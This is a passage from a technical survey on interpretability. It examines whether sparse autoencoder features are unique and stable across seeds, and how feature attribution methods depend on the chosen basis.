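as before, and the rebuilt vector is QDz + Qc = Qĥ. The error vector also rotates, from h − ĥ to Q(h − ĥ), and keeps its length. The penalty depends only on z, so the whole loss stays the same.

An SAE doesn't need a privileged basis in the layer, because rotating a dictionary along with the layer's activations gives an equally good dictionary. An SAE can therefore be used on the residual stream as well as on neurons, but the random-rotation control can't test its features. Training may not find the rotated dictionary, since Adam depends on the axes. Linear changes of coordinates that aren't rotations can change the loss, because they can change the length of the error.

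A sparse autoencoder's code can't be rotated freely, as a linear autoencoder's can, because it would lose its sparsity. Reordering the dictionary doesn't change which features it contains, but two dictionaries that differ in more than order can still have almost the same loss, so the choice of dictionary remains ambiguous.

### One vector with two sparse descriptions

Suppose a dictionary in the plane has three entries: d₁ = (1, 0) for "blue", d₂ = (0, 1) for "square" and d₃ = (0.71, 0.71) for "blue square". The vector (3, 1) equals both 3d₁ + d₂ and 2d₁ + 1.41d₃. Both sums are exact and have two active entries, so a TopK SAE with k = 2 has the same loss for either. A sparsity penalty on the sum of the activations is lower for the second, where they add up to 3.41 instead of 4.

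The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its entries that are linearly dependent, meaning that they can be combined with nonzero weights to give the zero vector. If two different codes, each with at most m active entries, gave the same vector, their difference would be a dependence among at most 2m entries. Codes with up to m active entries are therefore unique if the spark is greater than 2m. In the example, no two entries are dependent but all three are, so the spark is 3. This guarantees uniqueness for codes with one active entry but not for codes with two.

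Computing the spark is impractical for a large dictionary. *Mutual coherence*, μ, is easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine between any two entries. The spark is always at least 1 + 1/μ, so codes with m active entries are unique if

(2m − 1)μ < 1.

*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives a weaker condition, (m − 1)μ < 1, which isn't enough to guarantee a unique description. The example has a coherence of μ = 0.71, so it meets this condition with m = 2, but it still has two descriptions of the same vector.

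Both conditions concern the code for a dictionary that is already known. Determining the dictionary as well requires varied data. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem that guarantees a unique dictionary, up to order and scale, from a suitable set of k × C² sparse codes. Here k is the number of features active at a time, and C is the number of ways to choose k features from the dictionary. For 16 features with three active at a time, that is 940,800 codes. In practice, far fewer can be enough. With 50,000 eight-dimensional vectors, each made from three of 16 features, the entries of a TopK SAE had an average cosine of 0.97 with the true directions, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE.

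### Why language models may not meet the conditions

Typical SAEs cannot meet the coherence condition. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained dictionaries of 4,096 entries on activations with 768 dimensions. A dictionary of this size has a coherence of at least 0.033, no matter how its entries are arranged. The condition can therefore guarantee uniqueness for at most 15 active entries, but their SAEs used 40.

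The spark condition is less strict. Almost any random dictionary in 768 dimensions has the largest possible spark, 769, which allows up to 384 active features. Some SAEs have more active features than that. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained SAEs on a middle layer of the image model DINOv2, which also has 768 dimensions, and an average of 552 features were active at once.

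Even with a large enough spark, the guarantee holds only if reconstruction is perfect. Real SAEs leave some error, so two different codes may both be accurate enough. The dictionary may also contain groups of entries that lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. For example, twenty related features in a plane have a spark of at most 3, however many dimensions the layer has.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct its input perfectly without finding the right features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two features point in opposite directions and have activations of 1.0 and 0.8. They nearly cancel, leaving a vector of length 0.2, which the SAE reconstructs exactly by giving the first feature an activation of 0.2 and the second 0. Cui and colleagues prove that SAEs can recover the true features if the features are so sparse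 that two are almost never active together, and no two feature directions have a positive cosine. Ordinary text probably doesn't meet the sparsity requirement, since a single word can be French, plural and part of a recipe.

### How far different seeds agree

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, lists instability across random seeds among the failure modes of SAEs. The seed sets the SAE's initial weights, so two runs can differ even when they use the same activations in the same order.

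Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared two such autoencoders trained on an MLP block of Pythia-160M. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the entries of the two dictionaries one to one, maximizing the average cosine similarity, first for the encoder directions and then for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

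| Study | SAE | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 entries | Features shared by two seeds | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 entries | Features shared by two seeds | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 entries | Average cosine of paired decoder directions | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 entries | Average chance that a feature recurs in another run | 75% |

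The last row comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, who trained 96 TopK SAEs. They counted a feature as recurring if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some decoder direction in the other dictionary. This is easier to satisfy than Paulo and Belrose's rule, which also requires the encoders to agree. Song and colleagues averaged over good and bad matches and chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. The studies also used different layers and dictionary sizes, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

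A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance in hundreds of dimensions, but it still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Nelson and colleagues found that paired directions can agree much more closely than the codes do. Two of their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had an average cosine of 0.81, but on the same input, only about 40% of the features active in either SAE were active in both. With 40 active features in each SAE, about 23 matched.

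Common features recur more reliably than rare ones. Song and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of runs, while 10% recurred in at most 5%. The unstable features mattered less. Removing four times as many of them as stable features, to compensate for their lower frequency, still did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction.

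The unstable features were also concentrated in a smaller subspace than the stable ones, and this subspace was much the same for every seed. To test whether a shared subspace could cause the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a plane. The 80 recurred almost every time, but the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. In such cases, the data determine the subspace but not the individual features within it.

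Two runs can also disagree because the dictionary has more entries than there are true features. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 entries for 80 true features, its best matches to the true features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but two runs had an average of only 0.77 with each other. Training did not determine what the spare entries represented, so they differed between runs.

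### Dictionaries of different sizes

The type of SAE affects how many features are shared between seeds. In the GPT-2 experiments, an SAE with a sparsity penalty and about 62 active features had 0.3% unstable features, compared with 10% for a TopK SAE with 64. The SAE with the penalty also explained less of the variance, 83% instead of 89%. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of SAEs with a sparsity penalty, including that of Leask and colleagues, found more than 90% of features shared between seeds.

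Leask and colleagues showed that the features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns change with the size of its dictionary. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They then added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Features whose cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, so they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. One of these was a feature for the phrase "make sure". Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest.

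The other features overlapped with existing ones, and adding them usually made the reconstruction worse until Leask and colleagues removed those existing features. Some were narrower versions of one broad feature, a pattern called *feature splitting*. In an earlier Anthropic study, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

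Other features in the larger dictionary combined several features from the smaller one. For example, a small SAE might describe coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one feature has to be active per coloured shape instead of two. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and each has an activation of 1, combining them lowers the sparsity penalty from 2 to 1.41. This can happen even if the network doesn't treat blue squares as a special category.

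To see whether features in large dictionaries were combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. It described each direction using about four of 2,304 more basic features. The "Einstein" direction, for example, broke down into features including ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the basic features, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

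Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives feature splitting from the loss. At the lowest loss, no feature can be active only when another one is. If "ASCII in base64" is active only when "base64" is, an SAE can lower the penalty by replacing the pair with "ASCII in base64" and "other base64", so that one feature is active instead of two. The network may well represent the broader category, but the SAE can't show it as a separate feature. Dorrell also shows that splitting doesn't stop at any natural dictionary size. In the limit of a very wide dictionary, every direction that contains a data point gets its own entry.

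Agreement between seeds is therefore not enough. If the loss rewards "blue square", every seed may find it.

### Random transformers also give sparse, describable features

A stronger check is to run the same SAE pipeline on an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Some copies had their initial weights from before training. Others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, with or without the trained token embeddings. In a further control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token occurred.

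They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active features on each version, then sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model described each feature from the text that activated it, and used the description to judge which highlighted tokens in new text activated the feature. In many settings, the random transformers scored about as well as the trained ones. The noise control scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores followed a similar pattern.

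A likely reason is that text is already sparse. Each position contains one token out of tens of thousands, and a random network still gives different tokens different activation vectors. A dictionary with one entry per token would be very sparse and easy to describe. The SAEs for the largest model had 262,144 entries, about five times its vocabulary size, which is more than enough for one entry per token. In the smallest model, where the dictionary was smaller than the vocabulary, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

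Finding a sparse dictionary with sensible descriptions is weak evidence that training created those features or that the network uses them. Heap and colleagues did find one measure that distinguished trained networks from random ones. Features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth.

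Agreement between seeds also distinguished trained from random models, at least in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features fell sharply when they trained SAEs on a random copy of the model, even though the features could still have high description scores. Their dictionary had about a third as many entries as GPT-2 has tokens in its vocabulary, so each SAE had to group tokens or leave some out, and SAEs trained from different seeds may have done so differently. A dictionary large enough to give every token its own entry might be stable even in a random network, so this control needs repeating with larger dictionaries.

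### Making dictionaries more consistent

Nelson and colleagues trace the disagreement between TopK SAEs to three causes and propose a change for each:

- **Opposite entries:** Activations can't be negative, so the dictionary often needs two almost opposite entries for one direction. Allowing either sign, and keeping the k entries with the largest absolute values, makes the second entry unnecessary.
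- **Similar entries:** Features that are active together may point in similar directions, so that several codes fit about equally well. A low-coherence penalty adds up the squared cosines between the 2k entries that respond most strongly to an input. It is zero only if they are all perpendicular.
- **A weak encoder:** One matrix followed by a cutoff may not find the best code even if the dictionary is right. An encoder that revises its code five times has a better chance.

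On artificial data from 4,096 random directions, the three changes together raised the average cosine between paired entries from 0.61 to 0.999, and the overlap between active features from 11% to 99.7%. Results on real activations were mixed.

| SAE | Cosine, Pythia-160M | Overlap of active features, Pythia-160M | Cosine, DINOv2 | Overlap of active features, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 40% | 0.84 | 52% |
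| With both signs | 0.87 | 63% | 0.86 | 52% |
| With both signs and the low-coherence penalty | 0.86 | 53% | 0.85 | 59% |
| With all three changes | 0.80 | 38% | 0.81 | 36% |

Allowing both signs helped most in the language model. The full remedy gave the lowest reconstruction error but worse agreement than an ordinary TopK SAE. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training the more complex encoder. Another possibility is that real activations don't come from a single sparse dictionary. A better encoder would then only find more of the codes that fit.

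Wang and colleagues impose an order on the dictionary. Their training loss requires the first entry alone to give the best possible reconstruction, then the first two together, and so on, so the most useful features should come first. In a toy test with 100 true features, the average cosine similarity between dictionary entries and those features was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, they compared their SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs, which order groups of entries instead of single ones. The first thousand or so entries of the fully ordered dictionaries agreed better across seeds, but the dictionaries as a whole agreed less well. Fixing the order removes only the harmless ambiguity that matching already handles, so any further benefit must come from how the ordering changes training.

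Cui and colleagues reweight the reconstruction error so that coordinates that seem to mix fewer features count for more. They use variance as a rough guide to which coordinates these are. On Pythia-160M, this raised the average description score by 3.8 percentage points. But a higher score doesn't show that autoencoders trained from different seeds learn the same dictionary, and weighting each coordinate separately makes the loss depend on the layer's axes. In a residual stream, the coordinates with the highest variance may be outliers caused by the Adam optimizer.

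Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the dictionaries from several seeds, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE of the original size with the features most likely to recur across seeds. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. The method requires several training runs and can leave out rare features that matter.

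Song and colleagues propose making consistency a standard target by reporting the average cosine similarity between dictionaries trained with different seeds, alongside reconstruction error. This would expose unstable dictionaries, but it could also reward SAEs that leave out rare features or combine common ones the same way in every run.

### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose respond to the instability by treating SAE features as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Song and colleagues reply that exploration can start from a single run, but claims about causes or safety need features that recur across runs.

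*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors with references trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features strictly matched the reference with 5 million vectors, and 29% with 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on less data came close to the reference both in reconstruction and in how accurately the best single feature detected a given concept. Two runs on all 500 million vectors would probably not match completely either, but the results show that different features can do these jobs about equally well.

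Removing features to change a model's behaviour gave less regular results. Removing features for one class affected other classes to a degree that hardly depended on the amount of data. Results for unlearning a subject varied widely, but more data didn't consistently improve them. A researcher who tests an intervention directly doesn't need another SAE to contain the same features, as long as the test covers the situations where the intervention will be used.

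To test whether a feature from one SAE can be reused in another, Li removed a feature in two image models, separately removed its match from an SAE trained with a different seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. The match passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random decoder directions.

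The usual cosine threshold is too loose for this purpose. Let c be the cosine between two decoder directions, ρ the cosine between their activations over many inputs, and r the ratio of the activations' overall sizes. The squared difference between what the two features add to the layer, relative to the first feature's contribution, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

When the sizes are equal, this quantity is within Li's limit of 0.25 only if cρ is at least 0.875. Two features with a cosine of 0.7 can't meet the limit whatever the ratio of their sizes, even if they are active on exactly the same inputs. Calculating the quantity at the layer correctly predicted the output test's result for at least 98.7% of pairs, so a researcher can check most matches with little computation.

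Claims about what a model lacks also need more than one dictionary. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained with different random seeds, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features still had good descriptions. An auditor who finds no feature for deception in one SAE has therefore learned little about whether the model represents deception. A count of a model's features is similarly unreliable, since it depends on the size of the dictionary.

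### A procedure for checking a dictionary

1. Train at least three SAEs with different seeds on the same activations, and repeat this for at least two dictionary sizes. Keep the sparsity similar, and report the reconstruction error, because a less accurate SAE may be more stable.
2. Match features one to one between seeds, using both encoder and decoder directions. Between sizes, look for all close matches, because one feature may have split into several. The Hungarian algorithm gives every feature a partner, however poor, so also match against a dictionary of random directions to see what chance produces.
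3. Report the share of features that recur at several cosine thresholds, separately for rare and common features. For the features behind an important claim, compare when they are active and what happens when each is removed.
4. Train the same SAEs on a copy of the network with random weights. Compare the description scores, the range of tokens that activate each feature, and the share that recurs.

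If a feature doesn't recur across seeds, researchers can check whether the unstable features from different seeds span the same subspace. If so, they can still study that subspace as a unit, even though the individual feature directions depend on the seed.

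## Attributing an effect to one feature

*Attribution* means dividing an output, such as a model's score for a word, among the features present in an activation vector. Changing only the other features in the basis can change a feature's share, so the share can differ between trained dictionaries even if the feature has the same direction in all of them.

### One activation, two answers

Suppose a layer produces the activation (2, 1) and the output is the sum of its entries, 3. One researcher uses the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1). Another keeps the first axis and replaces the second with (1, 1).

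| | Axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Axes (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of each feature in (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Contribution of the first feature to the output | 2 | 1 |
| Output after removing the first feature | 1 | 2 |

Both researchers describe the same activation exactly, and both use the same direction for the first feature. With a second axis of (t, 1), the first feature contributes 2 − t, which is 0 when t is 2 and −1 when t is 3.

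This happens because a feature has two directions. Its *writing direction* is the vector that one unit of the feature adds to the activation. Its *reading direction* is the vector whose dot product with the activation gives the amount of the feature. If the writing directions d₁, …, dₙ are the columns of a matrix D, then the amounts c satisfy h = Dc, so c = D⁻¹h. The reading directions r₁, …, rₙ are therefore the rows of D⁻¹. Since D⁻¹D = I,

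rᵢᵀdᵢ = 1, and rᵢᵀdⱼ = 0 for every other feature j.

Each feature's reading direction has to be perpendicular to the writing directions of all the other features. With the second axis at (0, 1), the first feature's reading direction is (1, 0). With the second axis at (1, 1), it is (1, −1), which gives 2 − 1 = 1 for the activation (2, 1). The second feature's reading direction is (0, 1) in both cases, even though only the second axis moved.

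In an orthonormal basis, whose directions are perpendicular and have length 1, D⁻¹ equals Dᵀ and the two directions are the same. The other axes can then rotate among themselves without changing the first feature's amount. This doesn't work for features in superposition, because they can't all be perpendicular.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* that a feature's reading and writing directions can be almost perpendicular even when every feature can be read accurately. Because rᵢᵀdᵢ = 1, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is 1 divided by the product of their lengths, so they can be almost perpendicular only if that product is large. In the example, (1, 0) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0.71. If no reading or writing vector is longer than 2, the cosine is at least about 0.25, and if none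 is longer than 1, the directions nearly coincide.

### Classifiers of brain recordings

Neuroscientists met this problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and took large weights to show where a mental process occurs. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke et al., 2013) explains the mistake with two recording channels. The first picks up the signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). Someone who read these weights as a map would conclude that the signal is equally strong in both channels.

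This is the second basis of the example, in which the signal's writing direction is (1, 0), the heartbeat's is (1, 1), and (1, −1) reads the signal. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, although the second channel's average is the same in both conditions. The second channel is useful only because its noise is correlated with the first channel's.

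A classifier provides a reading direction w but no list of other features from which to calculate the writing direction. Haufe and colleagues estimate it from the data instead. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels x, their estimate is

a = Σw / (variance of wᵀx),

the covariance of each channel with the classifier's score, divided by the variance of the score. In the two examples, this gives a vector along (1, 0), as it should. The same formula can turn a linear probe on a language model into an estimated writing direction.

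The formula assumes that the rest of the activity is uncorrelated with the signal. If the heartbeat speeds up during the task, and the signal and disturbance each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the estimate becomes (1.5, 0.5). This wrongly implies that the second channel contains the signal. Features of text are often correlated too, so the estimate for "French" may include part of the direction for "mentions Paris".

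### A geometry in which reading and writing agree

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, look for a way of measuring angles that makes the two directions of each concept match. They study the last step of a language model, where the probability of the word y after the text x is proportional to

exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)).

Here λ(x) is the final hidden vector and γ(y) is the word's row in the unembedding matrix. The difference γ("queen") − γ("king") is a reading direction for gender, because its dot product with λ(x) gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king". The writing direction is a vector that changes these odds when added to λ(x), but not the odds for concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the word is French or English.

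Training doesn't determine how to convert a concept's reading direction into its writing direction, because a model's outputs fix the coordinates of its last layer only up to an invertible linear transformation, which can change the angles between concepts. Park and colleagues therefore require independently variable concepts to be perpendicular under a replacement for the dot product, which they call the *causal inner product*. If the causal inner product of γ and γ′ is γᵀMγ′ for a matrix M, then multiplying a concept's reading direction by M gives its writing direction.

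To estimate M, Park and colleagues assume that whether a randomly chosen vocabulary word is French is independent of whether it is masculine or feminine. This assumption still leaves one free number per dimension. They have no principle for choosing these numbers and set them all to 1, which makes M the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors.

In LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, most pairs of the 27 concepts tested were nearly perpendicular under this inner product. After the text "Long live the", adding enough of the writing direction for "male to female" changed the most likely word from "king" to "queen" and left the odds of "King" over "king" almost unchanged.

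The steering result isn't independent confirmation, because the log-odds at this layer are linear in λ. The change in the log-odds of "King" over "king" is the inner product of the capitalisation and gender directions, multiplied by the amount added. Both tests therefore depend on the concepts being perpendicular, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this pattern appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions, and the chosen M whitens the word vectors, which can also make directions perpendicular.

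The method also covers only the final layer, whereas researchers often attribute effects to features in the middle of a network. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) prove in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that no general rule for turning reading directions into writing directions works the same way after every mixing of the coordinates. Once an inner product is chosen, there is a rule that works the same way after every rotation. A researcher who steers a model with a probe's weights has therefore assumed, usually without saying so, that the ordinary dot product is the right inner product.

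### What each method takes from the basis

The sum in the first example is linear, so it doesn't show how attribution methods differ. If the output is instead the product of the two entries, it equals 2 for the activation (2, 1). The table shows the credit for the first and second features in each basis.

| Method | Axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Axes (1, 0) and (1, 1) | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
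| Gradient times activation | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 | The total, 4 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 1.5 | The total, 2 |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 1.5 | The total, 2 |
| Drop in output after setting one feature to zero | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 | Only the drop after removing both, 2 |
| Rise in output after adding one unit | 1 and 2 | 1 and 4 | The effect of adding a given vector |

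**Gradient times activation** multiplies the amount of a feature by the output's sensitivity to it. For an output f with gradient ∇f, the credit is

(rᵢᵀh)(dᵢᵀ∇f).

A researcher can calculate the second factor from the feature's own writing direction, but needs the whole basis to calculate the first. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) describes two natural attributions for a linear model: the weight of each feature, and the weight multiplied by the feature's value. If the other axes change, the weight stays the same, but the product may change.

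**Integrated gradients** avoids relying on the gradient at a single point. As *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) explains, a gradient can be near zero even when a feature has a strong influence. The method, which Arora and colleagues tried for ranking neurons, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline h′ to the activation h and gives each feature the credit

rᵢᵀ(h − h′) × (average of dᵢᵀ∇f along the line).

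The credits add up to f(h) − f(h′). A linear change of basis keeps the line straight and leaves the output at each point on it unchanged, so the total stays the same. The shares change because the new basis divides each small step along the line into different amounts of the features.

The credit each feature receives also depends on the rule for dividing the change in output at each step. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) treats several methods as different ways of sharing the same changes in output. One of them, Important Direction Gradient Integration, divides each change in proportion to the squared gradients. When the output is the sum of the entries of (2, 1), ordinary integrated gradients gives credits of 2 and 1 in the first basis and 1 and 2 in the second. The squared-gradient rule gives 1.5 and 1.5 in the first and 0.6 and 2.4 in the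 second, and all four pairs add up to 3.

Even in a fixed basis, the attribution also depends on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the baseline defines what counts as the absence of a feature, and that a path from zero may begin in a region where training never constrained the network. An all-zero activation vector may lie in such a region.

A feature's **Shapley value** is the average change in output from adding that feature, taken over every possible order of adding the features. In the table, Shapley values happen to agree with integrated gradients, but computing them requires the network's outputs at activations that depend on the basis. These are (2, 0) and (0, 1) in the first basis, and (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the second. A change of basis can therefore change both how the method divides the effect and which artificial activations it uses.

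*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists a requirement called *affine scale invariance*, under which a temperature should get the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. The requirement covers changes to the units and zero point of single features, but not changes of basis that mix features.

Ablation to zero replaces h with h − (rᵢᵀh)dᵢ, so it also needs the reading direction. *Directional ablation*, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues applied to random directions, needs only a unit vector d and replaces h with h − (dᵀh)d. Applied to (1, 0), it turns (2, 1) into (0, 1) regardless of the second axis. But it uses d as both the writing and the reading direction, which is right only if the other features are perpendicular to d. If (2, 1) consists of one unit of (1, 0) and one of (1, 1), directional ablation also removes part of the second feature.

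**Steering** adds a chosen vector to the activation, so its effect doesn't depend on the other features. But the choice of basis matters when a researcher describes the amount added relative to the feature's value. Doubling the first feature adds two units of (1, 0) in the first basis and one in the second.

Yao and colleagues illustrate the difference between these interventions with a study by Arditi and others of how chat models refuse requests. Arditi and others computed a vector as the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. They added this vector to activations, which made its length matter, and in a separate intervention projected it out, which used only its direction. Both interventions changed the models' behaviour, but they tested different claims. Only the projection depended on the assumption that the dot product measures how much of the feature is present.

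Attribution to a network's inputs can start from fixed quantities, such as pixels. If two networks compute the same function, integrated gradients assigns each input the same credit in both. This property, called *implementation invariance*, can fail for attribution to features inside the network. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026), which attributes predictions to genetic variants through a learned embedding, notes that equivalent networks with different embeddings can give different attributions.

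### Dictionaries with more features than dimensions

An overcomplete dictionary has no inverse matrix, so the writing directions alone don't determine the amounts. Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (2, 1) can have the amounts 2 − t, 1 − t and t for any t. Even if the amounts can't be negative, the first feature's contribution to the sum of the entries can be anything from 1 to 2. In an SAE, the encoder computes the amounts, so two SAEs with identical dictionaries can attribute different effects to the same feature.

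A feature can have both a reading direction, given by the encoder's weights, and a writing direction, given by the decoder's columns. Garg and colleagues note that differences between the two have caused confusion about which one is the feature's "true" direction. When there are more features than dimensions, linear reading can't separate all of them exactly, but the errors can stay small if few features are active at once. Garg and colleagues prove that for m features with at most k active, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for any fixed error.

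An SAE's reconstruction error also accounts for part of the effect. Suppose an SAE represents the activation (2, 1) as 0.9 units each of (1, 0) and (1, 1). Its reconstruction is (1.8, 0.9), so the features account for 2.7 of the output of 3, and the error (0.2, 0.1) accounts for the other 0.3. Removing the first feature while keeping the error lowers the output to 2.1. Removing the first feature and running the network on the reconstruction alone lowers the output to 1.8, but a quarter of that drop comes from discarding the error.

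*Circuit tracing* uses reading and writing directions to follow effects from feature to feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace a model's MLP blocks with *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but predict a block's output from its input. For a single prompt, they hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, as RelP does, so that the effect of one feature on the input to another is linear. In a version where each feature writes to only one layer, the effect of feature s on feature t is

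(activation of s) × eₜᵀJdₛ,

where dₛ is the decoder direction of s, eₜ is the encoder direction of t, and J is the linear map that carries changes from the first layer to the second.

This number doesn't depend on the coordinates of the residual stream. If an invertible matrix M mixes those coordinates, dₛ becomes Mdₛ, J becomes MJM⁻¹ and eₜᵀ becomes eₜᵀM⁻¹, and the matrices cancel. But the number does depend on the choice of dictionary. The contributions to t, including those from errors and token embeddings, add up to the total input that its encoder reads, and a different dictionary in the earlier layers would divide the same total among other features.

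Ameisen and colleagues include the errors as separate nodes in their graphs, as does *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). These nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a graph can show that an error affected the answer but not what produced the error. With the errors added back, the replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's output on the prompt, but it may do so by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also perturb features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph. They found general agreement, with some deviations.

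Neurons can replace transcoder features in the same procedure. The network already defines each neuron's activation and output vector, so a researcher doesn't have to choose an encoder.

### Why correlation with an output is not enough

Researchers often choose SAE features because their activations correlate with a behaviour, then intervene on them to change it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why the intervention may fail. A correlation reflects everything that tends to vary with the feature in ordinary text, while an intervention moves the activation only along the feature's decoder direction. If natural activations don't vary along that direction by itself, the observed data are compatible with any first-order effect of the intervention, positive or negative.

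In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature with the highest discovery score barely changed this. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, although it changed the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked this example after the main analysis, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

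The wider comparison used four model-SAE pairs. Guo and colleagues predicted the effect of removing a feature by multiplying the resulting change in the activations by the output's gradient. Among removals with some effect, this method predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases, whereas linear probes did so in 17% to 35%. The probes may have done poorly partly because they used only the last token, and so predicted no change for features that were active only on earlier tokens.

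The gradient calculation multiplies a feature's gradient by the activation the encoder assigns to it, and leaves the reconstruction error in place. It accurately predicts the effect of a specified intervention, but this doesn't show that the encoder assigned the right activation, because the prediction and the intervention both use that value.

### What to report with an attribution

Researchers who make a claim such as "this feature contributed 2" should also report the layer, the other directions in the basis and, for an overcomplete dictionary, the encoder. If they publish only the feature's own vector, others can repeat a steering experiment but can't calculate the feature's contribution.

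The report should also state how the researcher removed the feature, because setting it to zero, setting it to its average and projecting out its direction are different interventions. It should give the token positions where the researcher intervened and say whether the reconstruction error stayed in place. For integrated gradients and Shapley values, the baseline has the same role, so the report should state it too.

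Finally, the researcher should repeat the attribution in a second basis that has its own justification, such as an SAE trained with another seed or, in an MLP block, the neurons. *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology* (2020) shows a simple way to do this for any invertible change of coordinates T, which is to apply the same attribution method to f(T⁻¹(s)), where s = T(h). An SAE's encoder has no exact inverse, so with an SAE the researcher should list the reconstruction error separately in both results.

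If the feature's credit is similar in both bases, the claim doesn't depend on one choice of axes. A claim about a group of features may still hold even if the single feature's credit changes a lot. In the first example, the two features' contributions differ between the bases but always add up to 3. In a larger basis, a group's total under gradient times activation or integrated gradients stays the same if the change of basis preserves both the subspace spanned by the group and the subspace spanned by the remaining features.

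## Comparing and explaining representations without a single basis

Using a second basis can show whether a claim depends on the axes, but the researcher still has to choose both bases. Some methods avoid that choice by comparing whole sets of activation vectors, looking for the subspace that carries one variable, splitting up the weights, or translating activations into text. Each answers a narrower question than which features the network has.

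### Rotating one network onto another

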